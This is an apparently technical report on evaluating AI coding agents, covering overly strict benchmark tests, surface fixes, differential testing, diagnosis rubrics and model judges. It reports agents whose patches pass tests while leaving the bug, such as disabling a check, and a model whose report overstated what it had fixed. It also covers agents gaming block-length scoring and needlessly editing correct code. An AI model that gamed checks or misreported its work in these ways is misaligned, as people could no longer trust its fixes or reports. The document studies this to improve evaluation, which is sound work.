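A test can also require incorrect behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post about an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, gives an example from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of". They later corrected this, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it, and expects "false" instead of "true".

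Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. By the time of the audit, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, but no model could have scored above 72.6% if every fix had failed on all 200 tasks in the lower estimate. Some of those tasks have lenient tests, and on others a model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail.

### How strict tests distort a comparison

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how common strict tests are across whole benchmarks. Two language models read the description and tests of every task, but not the reference fix. Each model judged whether all the fixes would pass if competent developers who know the repository each wrote a correct fix from the description alone. A task counted as overspecified if both models answered no.

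On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the two models together flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because the researchers had no known fair tasks from Pro with which to measure false flags.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks. They regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% now passed. Not all of these patches are correct, since loosening any test lets more patches through. When they had Opus loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the ones they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

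The strict tests didn't affect all models equally. Three of the submissions used slightly different releases of mini-SWE-agent version 1. Under the original tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 372 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 371 and GPT-5.2 359. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, the models would have solved 420, 420 and 419. These totals are upper bounds, but they suggest that much of GPT-5.2's deficit may have come from unstated requirements.

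An evaluation built on one bug is even more vulnerable, since a single overly strict assertion can decide the whole result. Tests that reject correct fixes can also make a bug look harder than it is. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used for training. They found tests that reject a correct fix in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. If every model fails, an evaluator should therefore suspect the tests before concluding that the bug is hard. When a leading model scores zero on all five trial runs, Vrdoljak and colleagues require their task authors to investigate, because a broken grader would give the same result.

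### Rules for the test writer

Tests should check behaviour through a public interface, meaning the commands, functions or screens that users and other programs rely on. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives an example from a program for Linux machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A user reported that the program's help text left out an option. The test calls an internal function, `usage()`, and expects it to return the help text, but in the snapshot the function prints the text instead. A patch that added the option to the printed text solved the user's problem but failed the test. A fairer test would have run the program with `-help` and checked its output.

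The same applies to values inside a program. In a Django task, a user noticed that the username field on the login page no longer set a maximum length. The test requires a stored value to equal the number 255. Many agents stored the text "255", which produces the same web page. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test checks the page instead, and 22 of the 23 patches they regraded on this task passed it.

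Each assertion also needs a justification. The evaluator can go through the test line by line and note which sentence of the bug report or which documented behaviour supports each requirement. A clear convention in the existing code also counts, since the agent can read it. The evaluator should remove any requirement that has no support. In the SWE-Gym audit, about half of the tasks with strict tests had tests that checked behaviour nobody had requested. Unnamed interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices were each required in about a fifth of these tasks.

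Aggarwal and Hu's instructions for loosening tests include several replacements that work for most bugs:

| Strict check | Fairer check |
|---|---|
| The exact text of an error message | The type of error, and any information that the report says the message should contain |
| One value where several would be valid | Any of the valid values |
| Items in a fixed order | The same items in any order |
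| An internal variable or private function | The visible result |

For the Astropy task, a fair test would check only that the error message includes the names of the missing columns.

Test writers who have seen the reference fix have trouble noticing unjustified requirements in their tests, because the developer's choices soon seem like the only natural ones. The best remedy is to run the tests on several correct fixes written independently. For a single bug, two or three engineers can each write a fix from the bug report alone.

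Zhang and colleagues used a more targeted method. Two language models flagged suspicious test assertions, and coding agents then wrote fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the detail being tested. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected at least one fix that the models considered reasonable. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers checked 45 flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts, both found that neither the issue nor the code determined the detail in only 33 cases.

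For the idle-session bug, a test based on the reference fix might send one message after a long pause and then check that `session.trim` is `False`. But an agent could correctly replace the first `if` statement with `session.trim = now - session.last_active > IDLE_LIMIT`, which recomputes the flag every turn. The assistant would remember what it should, but the flag would still be `True` just after trimming, so the test would reject the fix. A fairer test leaves the session idle for 61 minutes, sends three messages half a minute apart, and replaces `ask_model` with a stand-in that records its input, to check that the model still receives the first of those messages on the third turn. Both fixes pass, and so does one that uses a local variable instead of the flag. The last sentence of the user's complaint justifies the assertion.

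### Loosening the test or adding to the report

If a correct fix fails, the evaluator can either loosen the test or tell the agent about the missing requirement. In one SWE-Gym task, stating the requirement in one added sentence raised a small model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. But only 184 of 588 attempts to repair tasks this way passed the researchers' checks, which also looked for added text that gave away the solution.

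SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to its task descriptions. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, these lists often include details of the original fix that the tests don't check. For a known bug, such details could point the agent to the faulty code. It is better to add a requirement only if it describes what users want, and otherwise to loosen the test.

A test can also become too loose. In another Pylint task, a user asked the developers to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a cache folder instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened version accepts almost any full path that contains the word "pylint". All 30 submissions passed this version, but so would a patch that put the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nobody had asked for. A test that accepts only folders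 on a list would be safer.

Writing new tests from the description avoids many of these problems. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve compared its benchmark DeepSWE, which has hand-written tests, with SWE-Bench Pro on 30 random tasks from each. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, and DeepSWE's rejected 1.1%. Datacurve was testing its own product and used a language model to decide which solutions were correct, but the gap is large.

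Tests written by AI agents are less dependable. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on large collections of existing patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at catching wrong patches, rejecting 89% of them, but they accepted only 50% of the correct ones. In a task about Caddy, a web server, the model's test required an error if a certain setting was empty, although the issue didn't mention that case. The reference fix still passed the test. The researchers counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so some of the disagreements may be due to flaws in those tests.

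Adding tests to catch bad patches can cause correct fixes to be rejected again. *SWE-ABS*, by Wu and colleagues, strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in this way. They report that they then inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests depended on behaviour specific to the reference fix. They had to revise or remove those tests. An evaluator should keep the alternative correct fixes and run them again after every change to the tests.

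## Catching fixes that hide the symptom and leave the cause

Tests with low coverage can also pass a wrong fix, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. A single fault can cause failures under many conditions, but a test usually tries only one, so a fix that handles only that condition can pass while the fault remains.

SymPy, the mathematics library, raises an error when a user tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off the evaluation of expressions, it also raised the error for ordinary points such as (1, 2). The check used a function called `im()`, which in this mode returned a result that Python treats as true for any coordinate. The developers corrected how the check interprets that result. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch by an agent called CodeStory that instead skipped the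 check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error for ordinary points, so the patch passed the tests, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates in that mode, a case the tests didn't cover.

Surface fixes take a few common forms. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) forbids agents to catch and ignore an error, to cover up a bad result with a default or a limit, or to write a special case for the reported example. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also describes partial fixes, such as one that repairs a program's JSON output and leaves the same fault in its XML output. An evaluator can design a test for each:

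| Shallow fix | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Ignores the error | Check the result, as well as the absence of an error |
| Replaces a bad result with a default or a limit | Use an input whose correct result is something else |
| Handles only the reported example | Use another input that triggers the same fault |
| Turns off the check that raised the error | Use an input that the check should reject |
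| Repairs one of several code paths | Reach the fault by another path |

### The right file at the wrong level

An agent can find the right file and still fix only the symptom. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed the runs of 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. Every agent failed on the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Twelve of those tasks needed at most ten changed lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take an engineer less than an hour.

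The researchers compared the best agents' patches for these 12 tasks with the reference fixes. The agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. But in 10 of the 12, they made the change at the wrong level or misjudged how far it should reach. In one, for example, the agent changed code that used a value, while the developers changed the code that produced it. In the other two, one agent abandoned a correct fix and another got a formatting command wrong.

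One of the ten comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, such as those on M1 Macs, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and keeps the original number in a separate attribute. When a user saved a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, the file contained the doubled number. Loading the figure doubled it again, so a resolution of 200 became 400 and then 800.

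The three-line reference fix for this task, matplotlib-23476, restores the original number just before the figure is saved. The best agent, which took 61 steps, found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display. The code that saves a figure would still store a doubled number if it received one.

The agent's patch passed the agent's own tests but failed the benchmark's, which check the behaviour where the bug originates. A weaker test might have accepted the patch. For example, a test could have loaded a figure on one of the displays the agent had edited and checked only that the resolution stayed at 200. The patch would have passed if the agent's change worked on that display, even though figures saved from other displays could still contain the wrong number.

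Tests that a model writes from a bug report can be based on the same misunderstanding as the patch. Wu and colleagues review an experiment on patches that had passed AI-written tests for the same bug. Among these patches, 22% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% of those by GPT-4o still failed the hidden evaluation.

Some of the ten failures may not be the agents' fault. Mehtiyev and Assunção judged whether a fix was at the right level by comparing it with the reference fix. Tasks that every agent fails also often have overly strict tests. In django-10999, the agent appears to have used the fix proposed in the bug report, while the developers redesigned the code. Each agent had only one run per task, so some might have succeeded on another attempt.

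### What human reviewers reject

Tests caught the Matplotlib patch, but people sometimes reject patches that pass. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported how project maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, judged agents' work. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one.

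Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their own project made years ago. To measure this noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. The merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

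METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, but a rejected patch isn't necessarily a surface fix. A maintainer could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, so comparing merge rates would partly measure how tidy each model's code is.

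An evaluator interested in diagnosis should therefore record why reviewers reject each patch, and count only the first two reasons as failed repairs. METR's agents also couldn't respond to feedback, as human developers normally can. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark, gives a narrower estimate because its reviewers checked only whether each repair was complete. AI agents built its 353 small projects with planted security flaws. Hidden tests then attacked each repaired project, typically in several ways. Experts reviewed 100 patches that passed these tests and judged 8 incomplete. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 100 patches. Even if the choice was random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

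### Vary the trigger

The easiest remedy is to test several triggers of the same fault. To find them, the evaluator can take each condition in the written causal chain and look for other ways to meet it, such as a larger number, a different type of input or another order of events.

For the idle-session bug, raising `IDLE_LIMIT` to 24 hours passes the previous section's fair test, which has a 61-minute pause. It fails the same test with a 25-hour pause, which sets the flag and leaves it set. A pass-to-pass test of the intended trimming would also catch it. After 61 minutes, the model should receive only the new message on the first turn, but with the higher limit it receives the whole history. This third test is needed anyway, because an agent could pass the other two by deleting the trimming code:

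| Version | 61-minute pause | 25-hour pause | Intended trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Reference fix | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Limit raised to 24 hours | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Trimming deleted | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Variants take little time to run, but each one needs a justification, like any other assertion. *SWE-ABS* describes a Django task in which a database password is passed to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test used a text password. A new test with a number as the password rejected 25 patches that didn't convert it to text. Those patches would crash for anyone whose settings store the password as a number. But the task, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords, so the test would need a justification from another source.

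### Run the rest of the project's tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something covered by other test files. Wang and colleagues ran all the available tests on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference fix passed. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

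The tests already exist, so using them mainly takes computing time and some checking. Wang and colleagues ran the relevant tests 20 times with the reference fix to remove unreliable ones. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the ends of lines.

A full test suite is better at catching new bugs than at catching an incomplete repair. Most of its tests already passed on the snapshot, which contains the bug, so a surface fix that leaves some of the faulty behaviour may pass them too.

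### Compare the patch with the reference fix

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences in what they do. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff that compares an agent's patch with the reference fix in three steps:

1. It looks for functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
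3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The projects' own tests had missed 215 of these.

A patch that differs from the reference fix may still be correct, since the reference fix may do things nobody asked for. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the task description didn't specify the right behaviour. They estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which would have inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points.

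Only 6 of the 22 wrong patches were partial fixes. Another 11 broke existing behaviour, including the SymPy patch, which removed the symptom by disabling a useful check. The other 5 contained unnecessary changes or plain coding errors. So a wrong patch that passes doesn't always mean the diagnosis was wrong.

Treating every difference as an error can distort a comparison. On the original tests, the agent LearnByInteract led another, OpenHands, by 7.2 points. Removing every patch that PatchDiff flagged cut the lead to 2.2 points, but most of those patches may have been acceptable.

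*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) applied a similar audit to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the tests on 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified. An AI auditor searched for inputs on which the model's patches and the reference fixes behaved differently. Counting any such difference as a failure lowered the score to 58.2%, which removed nearly a third of the passing patches. If the differing patches were wrong as often as those in PatchDiff's hand-checked sample, between 9% and 30% of Opus's passing patches would be wrong, depending on how many of the undecided cases were wrong. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different agents and auditors.

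Ma and colleagues also wrote formal specifications, which define mathematically what the code must do for every permitted input. A program can check a proof that the code meets the specification. Given a correct specification, Opus resolved about 95% of the tasks, and nearly all of those solutions also passed the proof check.

Writing the specification is the hard part. Opus did no better with specifications it wrote itself than with none, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Most of the rejected ones covered only part of the required behaviour, as an incomplete test does. The proof applies to a translation of the changed code, so AI auditors have to judge whether the translation matches the patch. For most teams with a single bug, a few well-chosen variants will be more practical.

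### Harden the tests with known wrong patches

An evaluator who finds a wrong patch that passes the tests can write a new test to reject it and run that test on every model's patches. *SWE-ABS* produces such wrong patches deliberately. A language model alters the reference fix in ways that still pass the original tests, and three models vote on whether each altered version is correct. A model then writes tests to reject the wrong versions. Together with other added tests, these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

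Zhang and colleagues used wrong patches that a small model had written while attempting tasks from SWE-Gym. They began with 1,854 distinct patches that passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 484 patches (26%) were wrong. Two of the researchers checked 15 of these without knowing the verdicts. One judged 10 incorrect and the other 12, so the true share may be lower.

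They then turned the scripts into tests. Each new test had to pass on the original code, on the reference fix, and on every passing patch for that task that they hadn't counted as wrong. This left 493 tests, which rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches. Of the 224 tasks with at least one wrong patch, 81 got no new tests, most often because every passing patch except the reference fix was wrong, so the researchers had no other acceptable fix to check that a new test wasn't too strict.

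The new tests worked less well on patches that the researchers hadn't used when writing them. In a later sample, the tests caught only 25% of the wrong patches, partly because they covered just 143 of the 512 tasks. A test written to reject one bad patch may miss a different mistake made by another agent.

Each script must give the same output on the original code and the reference fix, so it can detect only behavior that a patch newly breaks. If a surface fix leaves the bug in place for some inputs, the patched program behaves like the original on those inputs, and no such script can detect the remaining bug. The evaluator also needs tests that fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix, such as the 25-hour variant.

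The cost is modest if a model does most of the work. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on their whole audit, which also looked for overly strict tests. The evaluator should save both the new tests and the wrong patches, which can later serve as control patches.

### Let people decide the unclear cases

Automatic methods can find suspicious patches, but someone still has to decide whether their behaviour is wrong. To limit this work, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each patch twice, in separate calls, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings reflected whether the patch addressed the root cause, covered all the affected code and preserved the program's other behaviour. A security expert reviewed the 41 of 353 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points and judged 29 of them incomplete.

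The expert therefore had to review only about 12% of the patches. But both ratings came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. A team that uses this method should also have a person review a random sample of the patches where the ratings agree.

People also disagree about whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five reviewers for each. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. Generated tests can catch some human errors. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, such tests raised doubts about 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and six were right.

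With one known bug, a team may have only a few dozen patches, so a person can read every one that passes. The reviewer should see the bug report, the written diagnosis, the patch and any input on which it differs from the reference fix, but not the name of the model. The reviewer should mainly check where the patch interrupts the causal chain. If it acts after the fault has already produced a wrong value, the reviewer should look for another trigger that the patch doesn't handle, and run the program with that trigger before calling the patch wrong.

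If the bug report and the code don't make clear which behaviour is correct, the reviewer should mark the patch as undecided. The team can then score each model twice, counting the undecided patches first as passes and then as failures. If the ranking of the models changes, the evaluation hasn't shown which model is better at fixing the bug.

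## Scoring the diagnosis and counting false alarms

Even a carefully reviewed patch is only indirect evidence of the agent's diagnosis. To compare diagnoses, the evaluator has to ask for one, as a list of places in the code, a written explanation, or both, and score it separately from the patch. The evaluator also needs to measure how often the agent reports the same bug in code that doesn't contain it, because an agent that reports the same kind of fault every time will sometimes be right.

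### Coverage and precision

In DistDebug-Bench, Jiang and colleagues tell the agents not to change any code. Each agent returns a list of code blocks, giving the file, function and line numbers of each, with a note on how the block contributes to the bug. The grader compares this list with the blocks that human annotators marked as causal, and calculates two scores:

coverage = labelled causal blocks that the agent named ÷ all labelled causal blocks

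precision = named blocks that are causal ÷ all blocks that the agent named

Suppose a bug has two causal blocks. One agent names two blocks and gets one right, so its coverage and precision are both 1/2 (50%). Another agent names eight blocks, including both causal ones. Its coverage is 2/2 (100%) and its precision is 2/8 (25%).

Coverage alone would put the second agent far ahead, though it may have just listed every function related to the symptom. An engineer who followed its answer would find the whole cause, but would also have to rule out six blocks that didn't contribute to the bug. Researchers often combine the two scores into F1, which is 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision). The first agent's F1 is 50% and the second's is 40%. But the second answer may well be more useful to an engineer who can check a block in a minute, so it is better to report both coverage and precision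 than F1 alone.

The table shows results for six of the 13 models that Jiang and colleagues ran in the same simple harness. Each figure is an average over 120 bugs, with three attempts per bug.

| Model | File coverage | Block coverage | Block precision | Blocks named per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 2.8 |
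| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 1.8 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest block coverage, but its lead over Opus 5.5 is far too small to show that it is better at diagnosis, and Opus named fewer blocks. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest precision of all 13 models and the second-lowest coverage, because it usually named only one or two blocks. GPT-5.5's coverage was 10.5 points higher than the older GPT-5.2-Codex's, but its precision was 8 points lower, so some of the gain in coverage may have come from naming more blocks.

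Precision can also be too harsh. An agent that correctly explains a bug may list both where the program crashed and where the fault lies, and the grader counts the crash site as an error. To avoid this, the evaluator can ask for the cause and the supporting code in separate lists and score only the first.

Agents could also exploit the scoring if the evaluator doesn't limit block length, because one block spanning an entire file would include every causal block in that file. A reasonable rule would allow at most three blocks for the cause, each no longer than a typical function.

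These scores can be very coarse for a single bug. The idle-session bug has one causal block, so coverage is either 0% or 100%, and an agent could reach 100% by naming the only function it was given. A written explanation is more informative for a bug like this.

### Does low coverage mean a bad diagnosis?

Coverage is useful only if agents with low scores have generally misunderstood the bug. Jiang and colleagues audited 20 zero-coverage diagnoses from GPT-5.4 and found that only four explained the failure correctly, which suggests that low scores do generally reflect misunderstanding. Of the other 16, nine relied on a wrong hypothesis, five gave a superficial or partial account, and two missed the decisive link in the code.

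A zero therefore usually reflected a real failure to diagnose the bug, at least for this model. The audit included no diagnoses with high coverage, so it doesn't measure how often an agent names the right block for the wrong reason.

The researchers also estimated how much average block coverage would rise if the grader accepted every correct answer it had missed. It would rise by 2.3 points if they counted only the cases on which two AI reviewers agreed, and by 7.2 points if they used GPT-6 Astra's more generous verdicts alone. Both corrections are small compared with the 30-point gap between the best and worst models in the table, but larger than the gap between the top two.

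Their six-bug repair pilot suggests that diagnoses with high coverage are also more useful. For each bug, the same model and harness had produced both a good and a bad diagnosis, and the repair agent made three attempts with each and three with neither:

| Diagnosis supplied | Attempts that edited a causal block | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 18 | $2.02 |
| Low coverage | 0 of 18 | $1.54 |
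| High coverage | 9 of 18 | $1.34 |

One or two of the six bugs could account for much of the difference. The measure is also somewhat circular, because a diagnosis with high coverage points to the causal block, and an agent that follows it is likely to edit that block. One of the researchers checked where the patches changed the code, which doesn't show that the changes fixed the bug.

### Rubrics for written explanations

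An agent can name the right lines without knowing why they are wrong, so the evaluator should also grade its explanation. Jiang and colleagues collect an explanation from every agent, but their automatic score measures only whether it mentions the labelled functions. GPT-6 Astra mentioned 83.3% of these functions in its explanations, while its lists of blocks covered 59.8%. Part of the gap is probably because an agent can mention a function without blaming it for the bug.

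A rubric is more demanding. It is a written list of what an answer must contain, or a scale that describes answers of different quality. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, use a scale to judge patches for 489 tasks taken from three versions of SWE-bench. Their judge, an AI agent, first extracts the root cause, the expected behaviour and the important edge cases from the issue and the official patch. It then reads the submitted code and gives it a score:

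- 0 if the patch is empty, unrelated to the problem or fundamentally wrong in its logic
- 1 if the patch goes in the right direction but is incomplete or changes more than necessary
- 2 if the patch is correct and complete, addresses the root cause and has no significant side effects

The judge scores the test results on a separate scale from 0 to 2. Separate scores are useful because a patch can pass the tests and still get only 1 for its logic. However, a 1 is hard to interpret because a patch can get it by doing too little or too much.

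Yes-or-no items show more precisely what an answer lacks. *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI, includes 124 questions about codebases, 37 of which ask for the root cause of some behaviour. The rubrics for the 124 questions average about ten items each, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item in its rubric. Some items penalise an answer for containing something it should not. Three experts independently audited each task, and the researchers removed any item that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

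One question concerns SimpleLogin, a service that forwards email through aliases. The agent has to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user. The reference answer requires three observations from the running program:

1. The database allows two contacts to share a reply address, and the lookup returns whichever matching contact comes first.
2. Over several replies, the same address leads to different contacts and eventually to a different user.
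3. A reply that matches no contact takes another path, and the agent describes how it bounces.

GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same address and sent four test replies. It demonstrated the misrouting clearly, but it never tried an address without a match, so it failed the whole task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in the code but sent only one reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and never reproduced the problem.

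The third requirement would be questionable in a known-bug evaluation, because an engineer can explain why a reply went to the wrong person without knowing what happens to a reply that matches nobody. If a diagnosis must meet every requirement to pass, each requirement should be necessary to explain the reported symptom. Otherwise the score also measures thoroughness, and a thorough agent could score higher than one that understood the bug equally well.

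A rubric for the idle-session bug can be short:

| Item | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|
| Fault | explains that the code never clears `session.trim` after trimming |
| Consequence | explains that later turns trim the history again without another long pause |
| Symptom | connects this to the model receiving only the newest message |
| Trigger | identifies a pause longer than `IDLE_LIMIT` as the start of the problem |
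| No rival cause | does not offer another cause as equally likely |

An agent could pass all five items with one sentence: "After an hour's pause, `next_turn` sets `session.trim` and never resets it, so every later turn cuts the history to the newest message." Another agent might write: "The session state is not restored correctly after a period of inactivity, which causes the assistant to lose important context." This adds almost nothing to the user's complaint and fails the first four items. A third agent might blame an idle limit that is too short, which could pass the trigger item but would fail the first two.

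The most useful items require a fact that isn't in the bug report. If the trigger item required only "a long pause", an agent could pass it by repeating that the trouble began after lunch.

### Checking a model judge

In a large evaluation, a language model usually decides whether each answer meets each item. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) use one in *sudo L7* to grade 60 tasks with 1,287 criteria in total. Nearly every criterion has a note explaining how to apply it, including which alternatives to accept. For the fault item above, such a note could allow an agent to write that the flag "stays on" or that "trimming mode never ends" without naming the variable.

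The researchers never tell the grader which criteria are decisive. The software applies that information afterwards, so the grader can't easily adjust a verdict to produce a particular overall result. This also lets the researchers change the pass rule without regrading everything.

To test whether models can do this job, Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate graders with software engineers on five tasks. Each model agreed with the first engineer on 85% or 86% of 293 verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. These figures suggest that the models were about as reliable as a person, but all of them are probably too high, because both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own whenever the three models were unanimous. GPT-6 Sol, the model that finally graded the benchmark, was not one of the three.

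The candidates differed more when they had to choose the better of two attempts. Gemini 4 Argon made the same choice as the first engineer in 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 13 and GPT-6 Astra in 9. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but graders that seem similar when scoring single items may still rank agents differently.

Guan and colleagues report even higher agreement, with human annotators confirming their judge's verdict on 95.6% of 113 patches. The sample was demanding because the judge had disagreed with the automatic tests on 93 of those patches. Again, though, the annotators read the judge's scores and reasoning before deciding, and a well-written argument can affect a person's verdict as well as a model's. For an independent check, people should grade a sample of answers before seeing any model's verdict.

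Raw agreement can also look impressive when most verdicts are the same, as they were for the two AI reviewers that Jiang and colleagues used to recheck missed blocks. Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reviewers agreed on 87% of the blocks, but their kappa was only 0.36. Together, these figures imply that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. A judge that marks every answer wrong could also agree with people 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are wrong. The evaluator should therefore count separately how many correct answers the judge rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts.

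Accepting wrong answers is the greater danger with explanations, because language models are good at writing plausible ones. A judge that doesn't know the cause can use little except how convincing the answer sounds. When Guan and colleagues withheld the official patch from their judge, its scores for the submissions rose by 18.4 points. A judge without the ground truth would probably be too generous with written diagnoses as well, though that experiment didn't involve them.

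The judge should also have the agent's log so that it can check claims about what the agent did. One *sudo L7* task was to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened by saying it had fixed the labelling, although known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the real data.

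Failing an agent for an exaggerated claim makes sense when the evaluation measures how far people can rely on the agent's reports. In an evaluation of diagnosis, it is better to record such claims separately. An agent that identifies the unreset flag but falsely claims to have run a test has still found the cause, and the results should show both the correct diagnosis and the false claim.

With one bug and a few dozen answers, a person can grade everything in an afternoon. A model judge is more useful when the team plans to repeat the evaluation often. In that case, *SWE Atlas* recommends keeping the judge at one version and comparing only scores from the same judge.

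### Giving the agent repaired code

These scores don't measure whether the agent would give the same diagnosis if the bug were absent. To test this, the evaluator can run the agent on the repaired code with the same bug report and tools. The correct answer is then that the reported fault isn't there.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues built a benchmark called FixedBench on this idea in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the reference fix to each, and asked agents to deal with the original issue. An agent succeeded if it left the program alone, though it could still add tests, comments or documentation. This situation is realistic because bug reports often stay open after someone has fixed the bug.

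The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. With only the issue text as instructions, the agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks, even though the fix was the latest commit in the project's history and the tests were ready to run.

The researchers also tried three other instructions with two of the models. The table shows how often each model changed code that needed no change.

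| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is absent | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instructions also allowed them to report that it was gone. Allowing this had little effect on their ability to fix real bugs. When the bug was still present, Sonnet resolved 70.0% to 72.5% of the same tasks across the four instructions, and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 60.8% to 69.0%.

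Other changes mattered less. When the repository already contained a correct test for the fixed bug, needless edits fell to 27.3% for Sonnet and 30.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers removed the project's history and left the agents to install the software themselves, needless edits rose to 50.0% and 47.5%, respectively. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no clear difference.

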